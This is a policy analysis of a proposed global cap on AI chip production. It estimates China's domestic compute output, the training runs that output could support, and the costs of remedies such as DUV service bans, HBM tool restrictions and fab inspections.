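1,000,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^27

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate was Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a newer post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest run behind a 2026 model at 1.3 × 10^27, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and forecasts 2 × 10^28 in 2028. Both figures are an outsider's guesses. If they are about right, a million H100e could in theory perform a run nearly twice as large as any so far, but only a ninth the size of what the leading developers might run in 2028 without a cap.

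The real run would be smaller. Huawei reported 30% utilisation for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends, and a larger cluster would lose more time to failures, restarts and slow communication. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, assumes a large Ascend cluster makes progress for only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time, which would reduce the run to between 0.9 and 1.7 × 10^27 operations. Cunningham also estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of an Ascend 950DT but does eight to ten times as much useful training. H100e figures may therefore overstate Huawei's training capacity by a factor of up to two.

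A developer also needs chips for experiments, smaller test models and later stages of training. Cunningham thinks the final run may take a fifth or less of the programme's computing power. If one developer had all one million H100e for a year, a fifth of the useful operations would be 0.75 to 1.4 × 10^27. That is still close to the estimate for the largest 2026 run, but it assumes nobody else in China gets any of the chips.

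The chips would also have to work together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes an Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e, which is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. Horinger should have 141,000 H100e by early 2028, enough for 1.3 to 2.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days after allowing for downtime. At its current power per H100e, a million H100e would need about 2.1 gigawatts. Huawei says its network technology will soon connect up to 100,000 chips in one cluster, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). A cluster of that size built from Ascend 960DTs would provide about 100,000 H100e. Developers can also spread a run across several sites, though this slows the run.

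A shortage of HBM would harm reinforcement learning more than the pretraining before it, so the finished model might still be weaker.

The largest training run that a Chinese company claims to have done on domestic chips is far smaller than these calculations allow. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 48 billion for each token. The usual rule is six operations per active parameter per token, so with Meituan's 35 trillion tokens:

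6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

Meituan says the chips had less memory than an 80 GB Nvidia H800, which rules out Huawei's 910C and 950. Cunningham infers that they were 910Bs or something similar and that the run took about a month. Meituan also says training finished without returning to an earlier saved version. Nobody has verified this, and the company doesn't disclose its utilisation or failure rate. But the account is consistent, and it weakens the impression left by DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascends.

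Training LongCat took about a hundredth of the operations that a million H100e could perform in 90 days, allowing for downtime. Nobody has shown that Chinese chips can handle a training run close to that larger size. Chinese developers have had little reason to try, because they still prefer Western chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that this preference will last for years but argues that Chinese developers could train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

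A smaller run would need far fewer chips. A developer would need 43,000 H100e at 30% utilisation to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, in 90 days, or 58,000 to 108,000 with Cunningham's downtime. That is at most an eighth of Huawei's 2026 output. If a run of that size is dangerous, China has already passed the training-run test, whatever limit other countries accept.

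By the same arithmetic, a freeze would be loose. A year's production of 23 million H100e could perform 5.3 × 10^28 operations in 90 days, about 40 times the estimate for Mythos 5. Even if production were cut to a tenth, one developer with all the new chips could do a run four times as large as that estimate. To limit the largest runs, a cap would have to be so low that China's output would rival everyone else's.

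### How better algorithms shrink the problem run

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed number of chips becomes more useful each year. For example, Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion for each token. Cunningham estimates that pretraining took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the executive order's threshold, yet Western commentators have called K3 a frontier-class model. The estimate is rough because Moonshot hasn't said how much text it used, so Cunningham used LongCat's figure instead.

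Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support a programme on that scale. Each chip is equivalent to half an H100e, so a million H100e would be enough for 20 to 40 such programmes.

Using only some of a model's parameters saves computation, but less than in proportion to the reduction in parameters used. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a model using one parameter in eight gets three times as much from each operation as a model using all of them, and that a model using one in thirty gets six times as much.

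The next table shows how many H100e a developer would need to match a 10^26 training run from 2026 in 90 days, at 30% utilisation and with no downtime. The two rates of progress are illustrative.

| Year | Operations needed halve each year | Operations needed fall by two-thirds each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| 2028 | 11,000 | 4,800 |
| 2030 | 2,700 | 530 |

At either rate, by 2030 the chips would fit in an ordinary data centre, and a holdout could have bought or smuggled them years earlier. A cap on new production would then do little to prevent such a run, whether or not China had any fabs.

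A holdout can also train for longer instead of using more chips, but only up to a point. In a simple model from Epoch AI, a developer needs to finish by a certain date, so each extra month of training means starting a month sooner with worse methods. If progress multiplies the value of each operation by e^(gt) after t years, the best length is 1/g years. With a threefold improvement each year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1, so the best length is about 11 months. That allows 3.7 times as many operations as a 90-day run. The best length is shorter if the holdout's stock of chips is also growing.

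A cap would probably slow this progress, because finding better methods also takes computing power. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* says OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. With fewer chips, signatories would run fewer experiments, and a holdout would have fewer new methods to copy. It is unclear how much progress would slow, since researchers short of chips might also look harder for methods that need less computing power.

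### Whether signatories would stay

In the optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's output roughly doubles every year. Under a freeze, signatories would see it rise from 4% of Nvidia's to more than half in four years, and some would want to leave well before then. If a ban on tools kept Chinese output near 1 million H100e, they would have much less reason to leave.

A lower cap is more fragile because China's share of output is larger from the start and signatories would take longer to rebuild their own production. Under a freeze, TSMC's lines would still be running, and it takes about three months to turn a wafer into a chip. After a halt of several years, TSMC would have to restart idle machines, hire engineers and revive suppliers. Governments that expected this delay might leave the agreement early to avoid being caught unprepared. Keeping some lines in use for other products, such as phone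 chips, would shorten it.

Signatories would also have some warning. Epoch AI used satellite images to work out when buildings at Horinger opened, partly by looking for moving cooling-tower fans. Similar monitoring could show governments roughly how much computing power China was installing, even though they couldn't see the yields at SMIC. It would miss chips in storage and might not distinguish Chinese chips from smuggled ones.

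### Disagreements about the gap

Some analysts think Huawei is too far behind to matter. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap and says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, the production claim can't be true of Huawei's total output, because a hundred times 0.88 million H100e is 88 million, nearly four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The claim is about right if it covers only chips with Chinese HBM, which provide 121,000 H100e in 2026.

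The broader claim holds while Nvidia keeps growing, but a cap would stop the growth that keeps the gap wide. The claim also comes from a debate about export controls, where the aim is to keep the United States ahead. For anyone worried about a single dangerous system, output 25 times smaller than Nvidia's is no reassurance if it is still enough to build one.

The opposite objection is that a cap would narrow the gap by freezing everyone else's output while China's grew. A calculation by Epoch AI partly answers this. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, it would still be about seven times Huawei's output in the optimistic case for 2030. However, a freeze at the 2026 level would leave Nvidia with only 1.3 to 1.9 times Huawei's output. Delaying the freeze by two years would preserve much more of the lead, but the world would first add well over 100 million H100e, which would defeat much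 of the purpose for people who want a cap to slow AI down.

Companies inside a cap would also make some progress. An H100e limit doesn't count faster memory or better links between chips, so they could keep improving both. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia would also keep its software advantage, though perhaps not for long if Chinese developers had to use Ascends.

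The objection is therefore strong against a deep cut that leaves China's tool imports alone, and weak against a freeze that also stops them.

### Disagreements about enforcement

Chinese state media and Western opponents of export controls agree that restrictions speed up China's efforts to replace foreign technology. Global Times (2026) argues that years of controls have made China's AI industry far less dependent on American chips. Hindustan Times cites Bernstein's estimate that Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Hindustan Times adds that toolmakers such as ASML use revenue from China to fund the research that keeps them ahead.

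Controls are only one cause of the rise in market share, since Beijing has also subsidised toolmakers and pressed fabs to buy from them. Global Times has an interest in telling Washington that its controls don't work. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, thinks China will replace foreign suppliers whatever those suppliers do. IO+ quotes him as saying that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the MATCH Act "critical" to protecting allied dominance in chipmaking.

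For a cap, when China replaces imported tools matters more than whether enforcement speeds up the replacement. Losing those tools would limit the growth of China's chipmaking within a year or two, while its own scanners for 7 nm-class chips probably won't arrive until the 2030s. If enforcement brought them forward by two years, a cap due to end in 2030 would lose little effectiveness, but a permanent cap would lose more because foreign suppliers would lose their main leverage over China sooner.

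If China joins the cap, inspection is another way to deal with its fabs, because there are few of them. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT has three fabs in operation, each able to process around 100,000 wafers a month. CXMT is building two more and discussing another. SMIC and its licensees make the logic dies at a few sites, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants. Inspectors inside these fabs could count wafers and check yields, the figures outsiders find hardest to estimate.

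Most of these fabs would be hard to inspect because they also make ordinary products. CXMT would want to keep making memory for phones and computers, so inspectors would have to check that it wasn't converting ordinary lines to HBM or supplying ordinary DRAM for unreported AI chips. Counting logic dies at SMIC would be a better way to detect those unreported chips, since every AI chip needs logic dies, whatever memory it uses. Inspection also wouldn't prevent China from leaving the agreement later, and it would still have trained engineers and working fabs if it left.

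### What each remedy buys and costs

Governments could respond to China's production by restricting it, setting a different cap, or bringing China under the cap. The estimates in the table come from the calculations above and the earlier scenarios for scanner failures.

| Remedy | What it buys | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| End service for DUV scanners | Prevents large-scale growth, probably within two or three years | Up to $9 billion in ASML sales; fewer ordinary chips; retaliation |
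| Restrict HBM tools | Holds chips with Chinese HBM to about 0.65–1.9 million H100e a year | Lost sales for toolmakers; chips with ordinary DRAM continue |
| Set a higher cap | Makes China's share smaller | Allows larger training runs everywhere |
| Set a short cap | Ends before China can expand far or replace ASML | A delay, possibly followed by a jump |
| Bring China in | Counts and inspects its output | Concessions to China; it could still leave |

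#### Ending DUV service

Ending service would do the most to limit how much a holdout could make, and it would have the widest side effects. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain", according to IO+. But the same machines also make ordinary chips, and China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Hindustan Times warns that a ban on new scanners alone would tighten supply. If existing scanners also began to fail, supply would shrink, and the shortage would be worse for everyone else if the Chinese government gave priority to AI chips.

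ASML might also lose control of its technology. Hindustan Times cites @lithos_graphein, who expects the machines to pass to Aishengna. That company could hire ASML's local staff, take scanners apart and study their data. This might shorten the period in which China has too few working scanners, when a service ban would limit its output most. The European Commission has joined the Dutch government in opposing the MATCH Act, and Congress was due to decide in December 2026 whether to add it to the defence bill.

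#### Restricting HBM tools

A ban on tools for making HBM would do less damage to other industries. Epoch AI lists the machines needed for stacking chips and finds that current export controls cover few of them. American companies can't freely sell the tools that etch and fill the holes for the vertical copper wires, but Japan's Tokyo Electron can still sell etching tools. Machines for cutting wafers, bonding them and checking the bonds are mostly unrestricted. Many come from a few companies, including Besi in the Netherlands, EV Group in Austria and DISCO in Japan, so a small group of governments could stop the sales.

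They would have to act soon. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year, which suggests that Chinese companies are already buying in quantity. China's Naura showed its own bonding machine in March 2026. Even if they acted in time, the ban wouldn't stop a holdout from pretraining a big model on chips with ordinary DRAM.

#### Changing the level or length of the cap

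Raising the cap would reduce China's share of output even if its fabs made just as many chips. To keep Huawei's output below a tenth of everyone else's, other countries would need to make 10 million H100e a year if Huawei made 1 million. If Huawei made 12 to 18 million, they would need to make 120 to 180 million, more than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028 without any cap. Raising the cap is therefore useful only while China's output is small. It also makes the training-run problem worse, because members would have more chips to build a dangerous system themselves.

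A short cap would end before the years in which China could do most to undermine it. From 2027 to 2029, Huawei would make about 6 million H100e even if it were on track for the optimistic 2030 figure, or 9% of Nvidia's output under a freeze. China would probably still lack its own scanners for 7 nm-class chips. A known end date might also persuade signatories to wait instead of leaving early.

The drawback of a short cap is that AI could advance quickly once it ended. If algorithms improved threefold each year, each operation would accomplish 27 times as much after three years, and companies would run the improved algorithms on a sudden supply of new chips. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than that under a cap, but the gains could still be large. A short cap is worth having only if researchers and governments can use the time to make AI safer.

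#### Bringing China in

Of these remedies, only Chinese membership would limit runs in China that need few chips, provided the treaty also covered data centres. The concessions China would want for joining would depend on how much it could produce outside the treaty. On the figures above, that might be 1 million H100e a year if suppliers restricted HBM tools and Huawei made few chips with ordinary DRAM, or over 12 million by 2030 if they restricted nothing. Suppliers would therefore negotiate from a stronger position if they restricted tools first.

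They could offer chips in exchange for limits on China's fabs. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 3 million would be 13% of a frozen supply of 23 million. The Council opposes such sales because they would help Chinese companies catch up with American ones, an objection that would still apply under a treaty. But inspectors could track imported chips from the day they arrived. If China later left, it would keep those chips, but its fabs would be smaller than if it had spent those years expanding them.
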